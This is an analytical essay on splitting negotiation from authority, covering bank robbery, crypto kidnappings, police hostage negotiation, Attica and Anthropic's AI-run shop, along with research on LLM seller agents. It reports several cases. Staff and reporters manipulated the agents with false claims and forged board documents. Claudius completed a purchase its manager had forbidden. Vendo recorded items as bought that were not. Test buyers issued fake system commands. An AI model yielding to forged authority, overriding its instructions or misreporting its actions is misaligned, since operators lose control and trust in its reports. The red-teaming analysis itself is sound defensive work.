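With a time lock, someone can still hand over the money, but only later. Campus Safety recommends drop safes that stay shut for several minutes after someone tries to open them. A robber who has to wait in the shop risks a customer walking in or the police arriving, though he may decide to wait if the safe holds enough. If he knows the lock opens at nine, he can avoid a long wait by arriving at five to nine.

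The safe on an exact-fare bus stays shut however long a robber waits on board. He could in principle find out who empties it and follow them, or hold the driver hostage and demand money from the bus company, but neither would make sense for the sums involved. Chaiken and colleagues put the average takings from a token booth at about $150, and they did not think bus robberies were very different. The protection came partly from the driver's inability to open the safe and partly from the small amount of money at stake.

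A bank vault may hold enough to justify a kidnapping. Its time lock stops a robber who walks in during the afternoon, but offers little protection against a gang that can take a hostage the night before and wait for the vault to open as usual.

### Two keyholders at the Northern Bank

On Sunday 19 December 2004, armed gangs took over the homes of two officials of the Northern Bank, which kept cash for its branches and cash machines in vaults in central Belfast. The Irish Times' *Northern Bank accused changed rota, trial hears* reports how the prosecution described the robbery at the trial of one of the officials. Men dressed as police officers entered the more senior official's home, put a gun to his head and drove his wife away. Other men held the second official's family in their own house. On Monday the gang sent both officials to work with mobile phones and instructions. That evening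 a van that looked like a security vehicle collected two loads of cash. The gang stole £26.5 million.

Splitting access to the vault between two people is a form of *dual control*. It prevents one dishonest employee from emptying the vault, and it forces a robber to threaten both people, as the Northern Bank gang did.

The gang very probably went to the trouble of seizing two households because the vault was under dual control. Police said both men were keyholders, according to The Irish Times' *At least £20m taken in Belfast city bank raid*. In Associated Press' *Record $39M Robbed From N. Ireland Bank* (2004), John O'Connor, a former Scotland Yard commander, said the gang had probably picked two officials because the vault had two sets of combinations and nobody knew both. O'Connor was inferring this from outside the investigation, and no member of the gang confirmed it.

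The prosecution also told the court that the gang could not have launched the robbery as it did without knowing who the keyholders were and when they worked. It accused one of the two officials of changing the staff rota to put himself on duty that Monday. The case collapsed, and the judge found him not guilty. According to the Irish Times' *Trial for £26.5m robbery collapses*, the trial had revealed that other people could also have known who held the keys. The evidence that the gang knew whom to threaten still stands without the claim that he helped them.

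Dual control did mean that the robbery needed more people. O'Connor estimated that it took more than a dozen, with at least four guarding each family. Yet even if 20 people had shared the money equally, each would have received more than £1.3 million. The extra effort of coercing a second keyholder was small compared with what was in the vault, and his family became hostages as well.

A longer wait would not have helped much either. In The Irish Times' *Northern Bank man tells of ordeal*, one of the officials recalled the gang telling him they would take him away for 24 hours. They could therefore have waited for any time lock due to open during Monday's business.

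Schelling suggested rotating watchmen and police officers, or assigning them in random pairs, to make them harder to bribe and protect them from threats. That fits this case better than his suggestion of bringing in people who are hard to assemble, which would not have applied because the bank's own rota brought both keyholders to the same building. Suppose the bank had ten keyholders and drew two by lot each morning. A gang that had seized two keyholders' families the night before would have had one chance in 45 of holding the right pair. To be certain, it would have had to seize all ten families. The draw would have protected the staff only if criminals knew about it and no manager could overrule it. If a manager could, the gang could have gone to the manager's house instead.

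### Ransom demands sent to a colleague or relative

A bank robber needs the keyholder at the vault, but someone who controls cryptocurrency can usually send it from a phone at any hour. A kidnapper can therefore hold one person and demand payment from another hundreds of miles away.

In January 2025, kidnappers in central France took David Balland and his partner from their home. Balland co-founded Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency. Bloomberg Law's *French Crypto Startup Co-Founder Freed After Kidnapping* (2025) quotes the Paris prosecutor as saying that the kidnappers then demanded a large ransom from another co-founder. ForkLog, citing Le Parisien, reports that they demanded €10 million, cut off one of Balland's fingers and sent his colleague a video. Investigators let the colleague pay part of the ransom, which helped them locate the gang. Police freed Balland the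 next night, and the authorities traced and froze almost all of the payment.

It is unclear whether Balland could have paid the ransom himself. The separation between hostage and payer was clearer in February 2026, when kidnappers seized a French magistrate and her 67-year-old mother. The magistrate's partner, who held a senior position at a cryptocurrency start-up, was away from home, according to Digital Journal. *Mother and daughter captives rescued by passerby in France's latest crypto-linked kidnapping* reports that he received a photograph of the magistrate on his phone, with a warning that the kidnappers would mutilate her unless he paid. He went to the police. The two women spent 30 hours in a garage before they got out, and police later arrested five suspects.

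The kidnappers needed someone who had money, cared what happened to the magistrate and could receive a message, even if she had no money herself. A bus company also cares about its drivers, but its cash boxes held too little to make kidnapping a driver worthwhile. The French kidnappers stood to gain far more, and reaching the partner took almost no effort once they had his number.

Schelling saw that a kidnapper cannot expect a ransom if he has no way to reach the victim's friends or relatives. He suggested a law, which he admitted was perhaps impractical, requiring the authorities to confine all the victim's friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurred. Such a law would make it harder for the kidnapper to deliver his demand, which matters more here than the captive's inability to pay. Police who advise victims' families face the same problem with less drastic powers.

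Kidnappers can also be wrong about who has the money. iefimerida's *Γαλλία*, a Greek news report from April 2026, describes five people who attacked a home in Anglet, in south-west France, apparently looking for a cryptocurrency investor. They left with jewellery, laptops and phones, and after their arrest they admitted they had meant to rob the previous occupant. The residents could not have handed over the investor's cryptocurrency, but they were attacked anyway because the attackers chose the house believing the occupant could.

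A delay on large transfers might help if the owner could not shorten it. Balland's captivity lasted less than two days and the magistrate's 30 hours. Police freed a third captive, the father of a man who had made a fortune in cryptocurrency, after two days (Fortune, 2025). A week's delay would have outlasted all three captivities. Holding a captive for that long is difficult when, as in the magistrate's case, 160 officers are searching. But kidnappers would have to know about the delay before they chose a victim, and nothing on the outside of a phone shows it. If the owner mentions the delay only after receiving the demand, the kidnappers have good reason to think he is lying, and the captive may suffer while he tries to convince them.

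## Police negotiators who cannot grant demands

Police forces also separate the negotiator from what the threatener wants, but they use a chain of command instead of a lock. The officer who talks to a hostage-taker has no authority to give him a getaway car or money, but can at any time ask a commander who does. This is the escalation arrangement described earlier. It is a weak defense against threats, and the police use it for other reasons.

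### How New York divided the jobs

Louden (2019), who once helped run New York's hostage team, traces the practice to the Munich Olympics of September 1972, where Israeli hostages died during a rescue attempt. New York's police then wrote a plan for similar incidents. Under the plan, officers were to contain the scene and communicate with the captors, but it didn't specify who should speak to them.

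In January 1973, a robbery at a Brooklyn sporting goods store turned into a 47-hour siege with eight hostages. The robbers killed one officer in the opening minutes. Many different police officers and civilians then tried to negotiate, mostly without success, although all the hostages survived. The police department decided to choose its negotiators in advance, and by April it had given a team of detectives four weeks of training.

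The department chose detectives because they were experienced officers who worked in civilian clothes and knew how to gather information and interview people. It also kept negotiating separate from the armed unit that would carry out an assault. In *Negotiation Under Extreme Pressure*, a discussion among four negotiators from the New York police and the FBI, Cambria, DeFilippo and colleagues (2002) explain that an officer from that unit might suddenly have to shoot the man he was talking to.

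The department's manual also separated the negotiator from the commander. The Detective (1978), a journal for US Army criminal investigators, repeated the manual's advice that nobody should present the negotiator to the captor as the "ultimate decision maker". The separation spread beyond New York. In *A Team Approach to Crisis Negotiation*, Nelson (2009) describes learning it as a police negotiator in Jonesboro, Arkansas. His course book, by a retired New York negotiator, printed in giant capitals the rule that commanders do not negotiate and negotiators do not command.

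### From the hostage-taker to the commander and back

Wayne Fuselier, an Air Force psychologist, explained in the FBI Law Enforcement Bulletin (1981) how to handle a demand for $500,000 and a car within 30 minutes from a man holding hostages in a bank.

The negotiator first softens the demand by repeating it without the figure or the deadline, saying he understands that the man wants some money and transportation as soon as possible. He promises to start working on it at once and says he will try to persuade his boss but expects that to be very difficult.

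The demand then goes to the leader of the negotiating team, who briefs the commander. The commander also hears from the head of the tactical team, whose officers may have to storm the building, and decides what to do. If the commander refuses, the negotiator tells the hostage-taker he is sorry, but he couldn't convince his boss. Fuselier tells negotiators not to suggest an alternative, so that the hostage-taker has to think of one. If the commander agrees, the negotiator asks for something in return. Fuselier mentions documented cases in which a hostage-taker released a hostage for a single cigarette.

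Richard DeFilippo, the FBI negotiator in the 2002 discussion, listed several ways to refuse without sounding final, including "My people won't let us do that". Hugh McGowan, a former head of New York's team, added that his own officers usually blamed the FBI. He may have been teasing DeFilippo, but the remark shows that the excuse doesn't depend on proof. A hostage-taker cannot check who has forbidden what. Schelling's house buyer gained nothing unless the seller believed that the buyer's limit was fixed, whereas a police negotiator wants the hostage-taker to think that the boss might still agree.

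The negotiators in that discussion also said they try not to lie. McGowan's officers began by asking hostage-takers whether they wanted to be lied to, and none ever said yes. "My people won't let us" is therefore most useful when it is true, as it usually is because of the chain of command.

### What the police gain from the delay

Fuselier thought the hostages were more likely to come out unharmed as time passed. The hostage-taker gets hungry and tired, his anxiety tends to fall, and he may lower his demands. Hostages have more chances to escape, and the police learn more about who is inside. A negotiator who has to take each demand to a commander can delay without refusing to talk. Nelson calls bureaucracy the negotiator's friend. But delay can also leave officers tired or bored, so they make mistakes and may become impatient enough to attack unnecessarily.

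Lacking the power to grant demands also protects the negotiator's relationship with the hostage-taker. When a demand is refused, the negotiator can share the hostage-taker's disappointment because someone else made the decision. A negotiator who had the power to grant a demand, such as one for a car, would have to explain why he refused.

A third purpose is to leave decisions to someone who is not caught up in the conversation. In *Guide to Crisis Negotiations*, Wind (1995), a Seattle police negotiator, asks commanders to resist listening in. A commander who hears a man promise to kill a hostage at two o'clock may act on the threat, while a trained negotiator expects deadlines and knows ways to get past them by talking. Wind wants commanders to base their decisions on law, department policy and the protection of life and property. If they insist on listening, the team can wire a speaker to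 the command post.

None of these purposes is deterrence, since the hostage-taker has already committed the crime by the time a negotiator arrives. Many hostage-takers also never made the calculation that deterrence requires. DeFilippo said that interrupted robberies were far less common than cases involving suicidal people, people with untreated mental illness or escalated domestic disputes.

Commanders also grant some demands. The FBI would discuss anything and agree to small requests such as food and newspapers, according to Time's *How to Play the Waiting Game*. The New York guidelines printed in The Detective ruled out giving captors weapons or more hostages but treated almost everything else as negotiable. If the captor would not yield and was going to harm the hostage, the guidelines allowed an escape vehicle in exchange for the hostage's release. If that failed, they allowed the vehicle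 even without a release, preferably with a tracking device.

Fuselier described money as a fairly common exchange, particularly if the police deliver it while the hostage-taker is still surrounded. A hostage-taker who receives $10,000 can't spend it while police surround the building, and they will probably recover it when they arrest him. The cordon therefore protects the money far better than the negotiator's lack of authority does, but a company that pays a blackmailer has no such cordon.

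### Promises that somebody else has to keep

A negotiator without authority also has to make sure other people honor what he offers. Louden recalled two men in Brooklyn who had shot at police officers and were afraid of being booked there. Negotiators promised to book them in Manhattan instead, and the men came out. When the duty officer then asked whether he really had to make the trip, Louden said he wanted him to because they had promised the men.

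In a North Carolina prison dispute, officials agreed to move a prisoner to another prison. They drove him to its gate and then took him back, arguing that nobody had said he could stay. Louden thought this dangerous because it would make the next prisoner harder to convince. Fuselier's advice has a similar problem, because he recommends honesty but also suggests conceding the hostage-taker's main demands just before an assault so that he relaxes. A hostage-taker who knew this would have reason to worry if the negotiator's boss suddenly agreed to his main demands.

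### Asking for the person in charge

A hostage-taker who hears that the boss said no may reasonably ask to speak to the boss. A trained negotiator who has promised not to lie can follow ordinary procedure and offer to take the message to the boss himself. For him, this is a better answer than the one Police Magazine suggests to patrol officers who have to negotiate before a specialist arrives, which is to say the chief is out of town if a lie is unavoidable. The magazine also recommends keeping a list of lies so that nobody contradicts them.

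If the commander negotiated directly, demands would go straight to the person able to grant them. He would have nobody to consult before answering, and any refusal would be his own. He would also be bargaining while trying to direct the armed officers outside.

The police can enforce this separation because they control the telephone. Wind describes having the phone company cut off outgoing calls and set up a direct line to the negotiators. The hostage-taker can no longer reach his family, the press or anyone senior. This makes redirection difficult, whereas it was an easy way around the purchasing agent's lack of bank access.

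The commander can still interfere with the negotiator. *Negotiating with the Unknown* (Volpe, Cambria and colleagues, 2007) describes a coordinator on New York's team whose job includes keeping chiefs away from the negotiator. A chief might be impatient because the hostage-taker is blocking traffic or because he has theater tickets. McGowan told impatient chiefs that the FBI's average incident lasted ten to twelve hours. Most of his ended in two or three, and one chief congratulated him on beating the FBI. *Negotiation Concepts for Commanders* (Noesner, 1999) sets out training that the FBI developed because senior officers who did not understand negotiation could obstruct negotiations.

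Louden's 1999 survey found that 56% of responding police agencies had placed their negotiators inside the tactical team. He warned that a commander might then receive filtered advice, because the negotiators' reports passed through officers trained for assault. The person with authority needs to stay out of the conversation but still get an accurate account of it.

### Attica, 1971

On September 9, 1971, prisoners took over part of Attica prison in western New York and held about 40 hostages. The prisoners asked for outside observers, and a group that included politicians, lawyers and journalists carried proposals in and out of the yard. The observers could not grant any demands, but Russell Oswald, the state's corrections commissioner, had authority over prison conditions and accepted 28 demands.

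He did not accept an amnesty for crimes committed during the uprising. Amnesty became far more important on September 11, when a guard whom prisoners had beaten on the first day died, because they could now face murder charges. The local district attorney provided a letter promising not to prosecute indiscriminately, but the prisoners rejected it.

The demand then went to Governor Nelson Rockefeller. The observers begged him to come to Attica, but he refused. He said he had no constitutional power to grant an amnesty and would not have granted one anyway. New York's constitution does allow the governor to pardon only people already convicted. On September 13 state forces stormed the prison, and their gunfire killed ten hostages and 29 prisoners.

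The prisoners could see that the observers had no power, but instead of giving up, they asked for someone who did. The governor stayed out of the talks, much as later police manuals would tell commanders to do. This can delay a decision only for as long as the decision-maker is willing to wait, and his absence gained no extra time because the state was not prepared to keep waiting.

People still disagree about whether more authority in the talks would have saved lives. The McKay Commission, which investigated the uprising for the state, concluded in 1972 that Rockefeller should have gone to Attica before the assault. Tom Wicker, a New York Times columnist and one of the observers, had urged him to come, partly to gain time. Rockefeller maintained that his presence could not produce a settlement while the prisoners insisted on total amnesty. Heather Ann Thompson, in her history of the uprising,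 *Blood in the Water* (2016), holds state officials responsible for the deaths.

The disagreement is partly about which authority the observers lacked. Even with Governor Rockefeller's powers, they could not have promised an amnesty, because he could not legally grant one. But he could have postponed the assault, and someone able to promise the prisoners another week might have kept the talks going. Nobody can know whether a week would have been enough, since the prisoners would still have faced the threat of murder charges afterward.

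Attica's influence on police practice is also uncertain. Volpe and colleagues list it among the events that led to New York's team, while Louden says it changed no police policy at the time and that negotiators studied it later. The Army journal made prisons an exception to its advice to contain and negotiate, and usually recommended an assault in the first hours, before prisoners could organize. In 2002 DeFilippo still described immunity as a common demand in prison disturbances and a possible obstacle. McGowan noted that prisoners often have their own negotiators, who, like police negotiators, must go back to their boss.

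### The family's communicator

In a kidnapping for ransom, a relative or colleague often speaks to the kidnappers while police or private consultants advise in the background. Consultants commonly recommend that this *communicator* not be the person who decides what to pay. A small group of relatives or company managers sets the next offer, and the communicator passes it on. If the kidnappers demand another $50,000 during a call, the communicator can say that she has to ask the family.

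This gives the family time to think and keeps a frightened person from agreeing to a sum on the telephone. The kidnapper can still tell from the communicator's offers that somebody can pay, and the family normally wants him to believe that a deal is possible. As in a siege, the separation is meant to improve the bargaining after a threat has been made.

In a kidnapping, the family has much less control over the conversation than the police have in a siege. Dolnik (2003), in *Contrasting Dynamics of Crisis Negotiations*, identifies which conditions on an FBI list for a negotiable hostage incident most contemporary kidnappings fail to meet. They include a contained location, time to build trust and access to the captor who makes the decisions. A kidnapper at an unknown address can hang up on the communicator and call the victim's father. The French kidnappers described earlier chose whom to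 contact.

The last of those conditions shows that the police want their own negotiator to have no authority but want to talk to someone who has plenty. Kidnappers can do the same to a family by choosing a caller who always has to ask his boss.

### Success rates without a comparison

The best-known claim of success comes from New York. *Hostage Negotiations*, an account of the program's early years, states that no hostage, perpetrator or police officer had been killed since the program began in 1973. The program's first commander, Frank Bolz, responded to some 285 incidents before he retired in 1982, according to the NYPD's *Talk to Me*. The record did not stay perfect; in 2002 Cambria described a case from many years earlier in which a man shot his two children after a day of negotiations.

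Wind reports that Seattle's negotiators resolved 21 incidents in 1993 and 32 in 1994, spending about 12.5 negotiator-hours on each. With three negotiators on a team, that is roughly four hours per incident. He gives no figures for similar incidents without negotiators, some of which would also have ended peacefully.

Even a good comparison between police forces with and without negotiators would provide little evidence about the effect of the negotiator's lack of authority. New York introduced trained negotiators, containment and a policy of waiting at about the same time, and any of these could have saved lives. Louden's survey could not separate their effects either, because 275 of the 276 agencies in his analysis had a negotiating team, and he asked for opinions about effectiveness instead of measuring outcomes. To isolate the effect of lacking authority, someone would have to compare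 negotiators who could grant demands with equally trained negotiators who could not.

Single cases are also hard to interpret. Nelson spent twelve hours in 2007 trying to persuade a man in Jonesboro to release his estranged wife. Police eventually cut off the utilities and used tear gas, and the man killed her and then himself. Nelson blamed the lack of a trained team, but the tear gas or the man's own intentions may have mattered more. McGowan said the New York negotiators had a lot of data from a quarter-century of experience but "haven't really put it to the test".

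## Anthropic's shop, where a sales agent answered to a manager agent

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, let an AI agent called Claudius run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic ran the experiment, Project Vend, with Andon Labs, which tests AI systems for safety. Claudius later had to take its financial decisions to a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, much as a police negotiator takes demands to a commander.

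The published accounts mention no threats against either agent. The customers were mostly Anthropic employees who enjoyed talking a shopkeeper into a bargain, so the project is evidence about persuasion and not extortion. It is still useful because Anthropic counted some of the concessions customers got before and after adding the manager.

### One agent in control of the prices

The first phase lasted about a month in the spring of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, changed them on the shop's checkout and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The agent that negotiated with customers therefore also controlled the prices.

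Customers soon took advantage of this. Anthropic reported that they talked Claudius into issuing numerous discount codes, and that many other people then used those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted them. It also gave some items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount in a shop where 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. In CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, said a colleague had tricked Claudius out of $200 by claiming it had already promised a discount.

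The shop also had problems that didn't come from customer pressure. Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without doing any research, and the shop's steepest loss came when it bought a large number of them to sell for less than it had paid.

In *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview, Andon Labs' founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, explained why they added a manager agent. Petersson said that developers had trained the model to be a helpful assistant, and that the helpful answer to someone who asks for a free item is yes. He and Backlund therefore instructed the manager to put profit first.

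### What Claudius could no longer do

Cash set Claudius sales targets, and Claudius had to report back in their shared Slack channel. This arrangement counts as separation only if Claudius lost the power to give discounts, rather than just being told to ask first.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the report on the second phase, mentions only one power that Claudius lacked. Claudius had no payment interface, so it had to check with a human before buying anything. But this was also true in the first phase, and the restriction applied to payments to suppliers, not to the prices it charged customers.

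Cash restricted Claudius's prices in a message: "All financial decisions require CEO approval. No pricing under 50% margin." Anthropic does not describe any software that would have rejected a lower price or held it until Cash approved. Based on the published evidence, Claudius was supposed to ask before giving a discount but could probably have given one without asking. This combines an instruction with escalation, the two weakest of the four arrangements described at the start.

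Claudius sometimes remembered the rule too late. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius asked that employee to become the shop's security officer and began negotiating a wage, offering $10 an hour, well below California's minimum. Claudius replied that the CEO would have to approve the hire anyway, but only after another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone.

A later incident shows more directly that Cash's orders did not block anything. By the time of the podcast, the agents ran on a newer model and could buy goods from Amazon themselves. Backlund said Cash ordered Claudius not to make a particular purchase because Cash would handle it. Claudius had already started the checkout and finished it without reading the message. Its announcement of the purchase appeared directly below Cash's message, and Cash complained that this was the third time.

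### Fewer discounts and more refunds

Anthropic reports that after Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many, or roughly eight in every nine requests.

This ratio covers only the requests that Claudius sent to Cash. It leaves out any favors Claudius granted without asking, and any effect Cash had by making Claudius turn down more customers itself because it expected Cash to object. But requests that did reach Cash were very likely to be approved.

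Over the same period, Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic describes these as replacing discounts, and notes that a discount gives up part of a sale's revenue while a refund or credit gives up all of it. Schelling's house seller did something similar when he accepted the buyer's limit on the house and asked for more money for the curtains. The instructions to Claudius and Cash concerned prices and margins, and a refund doesn't change the checkout price.

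Anthropic published these changes as proportions, without saying how many refunds or discounts there were or what they cost, so the figures don't show whether customers got less overall. The table applies the reported changes to an invented shop where every item costs $20 and a discount takes $5 off.

| Concession | Reported change | Number before | Number after | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
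| Discounts | Down about 80% | 100 | 20 | $500 | $100 |
| Free items | Halved | 20 | 10 | $400 | $200 |
| Refunds | Tripled | 10 | 30 | $200 | $600 |
| Store credits | Doubled | 10 | 20 | $200 | $400 |
| Total | | 140 | 80 | $1,300 | $1,300 |

In this shop, the number of concessions falls by 43%, but their total cost doesn't change. If the shop had started with five refunds and five credits instead of ten of each, the cost would have fallen from $1,100 to $800. So an 80% fall in discounts could come with a large saving or none.

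Some of the extra refunds may not have resulted from leniency. In the second phase, Claudius could create payment links and collect money before ordering an item. A customer who had paid in advance would need a refund if the order fell through. The business also opened in New York and London, and more sales normally bring more refunds. Anthropic doesn't separate refunds that the shop owed from those that customers talked it into.

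A company that cuts off its agent's access to cash could see the same shift, with the agent offering longer warranties, waiving fees or accepting returns instead. The company would need to count every kind of concession to know whether the restriction saved money.

### Two agents built on one model

Anthropic concluded that Cash "wasn't much help, and might even have been a hindrance". It said Cash shared many of Claudius's weaknesses because both ran on the same model. It also suspected that training the model to be helpful had led both agents to make business decisions the way a friend who wants to be nice would.

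According to Backlund, Cash began as a strict manager who watched the margins. Claudius would then explain that a particular customer was in a difficult situation and should get a discount, and Cash would agree to make an exception. After enough of these exchanges, the two agents held the same view. Petersson guessed that their long conversations filled up the text each agent was working from, so they responded mostly to each other and drifted back toward the underlying model's behavior as a helpful assistant. Nobody has tested this on the shop. It would also fit the nights when the agents, left alone, exchanged increasingly ecstatic messages about "eternal transcendence".

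A manager's review adds protection only if the manager sometimes disagrees with the sales agent. Suppose a hard-luck story persuades each agent half the time. It will persuade both only a quarter of the time if they judge it independently, but half the time if whatever persuades one also persuades the other. In the second case, the manager makes no difference. Cash approved eight in nine requests, which looks closer to the second case, although some of those customers may have had good reasons for asking.

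Both agents could also miss the same problem. An engineer asked Claudius to lock in a January price for a large quantity of onions. Cash liked the idea and proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the shop paying the difference if the market price was higher. If the price had reached $0.90 a pound, the shop would have owed the engineer $100. Neither agent noticed that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. Another employee told them, and Cash canceled the deal.

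Cash, Claudius's manager, wrote directly to the engineer about the onions, so customers did not always have to go through Claudius. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a system diagram that shows Cash communicating with employees over Slack as well as with the other agents, so customers who could not get what they wanted from Claudius could apparently ask Cash.

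Most customers only had to persuade Claudius, which then helped persuade Cash by presenting their case. The gang at the Northern Bank, by contrast, had to coerce both keyholders. A police commander hears from the tactical team as well as the negotiator, but Anthropic mentions no comparable source of advice for Cash.

Building the manager on another company's model might make the two agents less likely to fail together, but Anthropic did not try this. Other developers also train their models to be helpful, so a different model could still give in to the same hard-luck story. Anthropic had warned in its report on the first phase that agents built on similar models might go wrong for similar reasons, though it was discussing many businesses across an economy rather than a manager and its subordinate.

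### Disputing who is in charge

The customers knew about Cash because Claudius had asked them to vote on the new manager's name. An employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg", and a colleague persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that their whole part of the organization had voted for it. Petersson recalled that another suggestion received 164,000 votes after its author convinced Claudius that every Apple employee supported it.

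Claudius then confused choosing a name for the manager with choosing the manager, and announced that Mihir had been elected CEO. Anthropic says the people overseeing the project had to take control back and give it to Cash, while Petersson remembered Mihir resigning the next day. In both accounts, an employee managed the shop for a time because Claudius believed he was the manager.

Reporters at The Wall Street Journal went further, and Anthropic confirms that they found creative ways to get things for free. WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025), a notice for a December radio interview, reports that Anthropic had lent the newspaper's staff a machine. Anthropic also confirms that it gave the reporters both the earlier setup and the one with Cash because its own employees were losing interest in tricking the agents.

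These details come from a second-hand account in Futurism. Prices dropped to zero, and Claudius ordered wine, a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. Cash ended the giveaway. A reporter then produced forged documents in which the company's board appeared to suspend Cash's authority and halt all for-profit sales. Cash resisted at first but gave in, and Claudius made everything free again. By the end, the shop was about $1,000 in debt.

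For a while, the manager, Cash, did the job Anthropic gave it. The reporter got around it by challenging its authority to decide instead of asking it for a better price. Schelling's buyer could hold firm because his board had no way to meet and change his instructions. But anyone could forge a decision from Cash's board, and Cash apparently had no reliable way to check with the real one.

A price floor in the checkout software would have applied no matter who the agents believed was in charge. If an agent controls payments, an extortionist could exploit the same weakness by forging an order from management to pay. But the newsroom trial does not show how often that would work, because it was a single trial with a few snacks and gadgets at stake, and the reporters were trying to break the shop.

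Customers who knew that Claudius needed approval also had little reason to stop asking, since they lost nothing if they were refused. Anthropic's employees eventually pressed for deals less often, but Anthropic says this was largely because they had moved on to other tricks.

### Why the shop began to make money

The shop's finances improved in the second phase. The weekly chart that The Decoder describes shows heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady profits from October. Anthropic thinks the improvement may have happened in spite of Cash.

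It gives procedures more credit. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before quoting them, which made its prices higher and its delivery estimates longer. It could also now see what the shop had paid for each item. Neither change required Claudius to judge whether a customer deserved a favor. Better instructions also reduced unwise discounts.

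Anthropic was happier with a third agent, Clothius, which designed and ordered custom clothing and other merchandise while Claudius sold food and drink. It thinks this was partly because the work was clearly divided. But the work was divided by product, so the result is little evidence about the effect of separating the agent that talks to customers from the one that can give them money.

Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5, added tools and rewrote instructions, and many of these changes overlapped. Meanwhile, the customers grew tired of haggling. The 80% fall in discounts therefore cannot measure Cash's effect. A fairer test would send the same requests to Claudius alone, to Claudius with Cash, and to Claudius with a manager built on a different model, and would record the total value of what customers obtained. Anthropic has published no such test.

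### Later versions in 2026

Backlund said that with newer models, Cash now takes on new projects, such as selling a mystery box, while Claudius handles everyday requests. Claudius has also become better at not quoting prices that are too low, so a manager needs to stop it less often. If he is right, improving the sales agent helped the shop's prices more than supervising it had.

Andon Labs has also opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Sweden. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each has a lead agent above other agents that handle purchasing, deliveries and customer communication. Petersson told Lichtenberg he doubted people could run the original vending machine much better, but Petersson has an interest in saying so, and the article gives no figures for discounts or refunds.

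Before a Fortune conference in June 2026, about 25 of the magazine's editors and reporters tried to trick Vendo, another Andon Labs agent, which was buying supplies for the event. One of them forged a letter on hotel stationery, naming senior Fortune staff, to make a request look official. Vendo refused the request, and also refused to hand control to a human. It coped less well with dozens of requests at once, and recorded some items as bought when it hadn't bought them.

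The refusal of the letter is encouraging after what happened in the newsroom, but the two tests differed. Petersson responded with relief that illegal goods were not easy to get, which suggests that the letter was meant to authorize a purchase Vendo would have refused anyway. The first version of Claudius had also turned down orders for sensitive items, but gave away a tungsten cube the same month. Lichtenberg mentions no attempt to talk Vendo into a refund or a lower price.

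## A seller agent whose offers pass through a fixed rule

The manager agent in Anthropic's shop was a language model that could be persuaded by a good story. A company could instead use ordinary software to compare each offer with a fixed limit, because a story would not affect the result.

One reason to pass a seller agent's offers through a fixed rule is that agents often break limits that exist only in their instructions. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Each model played both buyer and seller. The researchers instructed the buyer to reject any deal above its budget and the seller not to sell below its wholesale cost, but nothing in the software enforced either limit.

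Depending on the model, buyer agents exceeded their budgets in 0.36% (GPT-4o-mini) to 11.76% (Qwen2.5-7B) of cases, and seller agents went below cost in 0.31% (o4-mini) to 7.91% (Qwen2.5-7B). Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000, but whose agent agreed to pay $900.

Breaches were most common when the buyer's budget was low. No buyer broke a budget that was at least as high as the retail price. In one setting, Zhu and colleagues gave buyers only 80% of the seller's cost, so the only correct result was no deal. Qwen2.5-7B sold at a loss in almost 18.5% of those cases, and o4-mini sometimes did too, though it never did at any other budget. A company that sets realistic budgets would see fewer breaches than the averages suggest, and newer models may be more reliable. But these agents broke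 their limits during ordinary haggling, without any threats.

### How an $85 offer becomes a $90 offer

In *Organizational Control Layer* (Shi, Mo and colleagues, 2026), the model only proposes an action, such as a price or a refund, in a format that software can read. A separate layer checks the proposal against the company's limits and approves, revises, blocks or escalates it. Only the layer's output reaches the customer, and the layer records each decision.

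Suppose a seller will not go below $90, but a persistent buyer persuades the agent to propose $85. Without the layer, the buyer receives the $85 offer and can accept it. With the layer, the software checks the offer against the $90 minimum, which the buyer's persuasion has not changed. It logs the violation, changes the price to $90 and sends that instead.

In the full design, escalation could mean sending a difficult case to a person. In the experiment, Shi and colleagues counted 48 escalations with GPT-5.4, but each was a fixed calculation like the one that turned $85 into $90, so the buyer had no second decision-maker to persuade. The results below would not apply to a company that sent those cases to a sales manager.

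### Fifty hostile buyers

Shi and colleagues adapted their test from AgenticPay, a set of simulated markets in which buyer and seller agents bargain without knowing each other's price limits. They used a language model to write 50 hostile buyer profiles, ten for each of five types. One type invented personal crises and threatened to shame the seller publicly unless the price fell. Another tried to obtain the seller's bank details, and a third issued fake system commands to get refunds. A fourth refused to say what it wanted, and the fifth wasted time. Every buyer could pay up to $120, and the seller's minimum was $90. The opening price was $180, and the talks could last up to ten rounds.

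Without the layer, a GPT-5.4 seller agent did something forbidden in 88% of the negotiations, and only 12% ended in a valid agreement, meaning one without any violation. With the layer, the agent did nothing forbidden in any negotiation, and 96% ended in a valid agreement. The negotiations also took about half as many rounds.

The zero is unsurprising for prices, because software that raises every price below $90 to $90 cannot let an $85 offer through. The 96% is more informative, because a strict rule could easily have ruined most of the sales.

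The threats of public shaming make this test more like extortion than the haggling in Anthropic's shop was. But only a fifth of the buyer profiles were of the type that made these threats, and Shi and colleagues don't report results by type. Their scoring also leaves out any harm to the seller from a shaming campaign after a refusal. The test therefore shows that a threat could not push the price below $90, but it doesn't show whether buyers would stop making threats or how much a refusal would harm the seller.

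A separate run compared six versions of the seller on the same 50 profiles.

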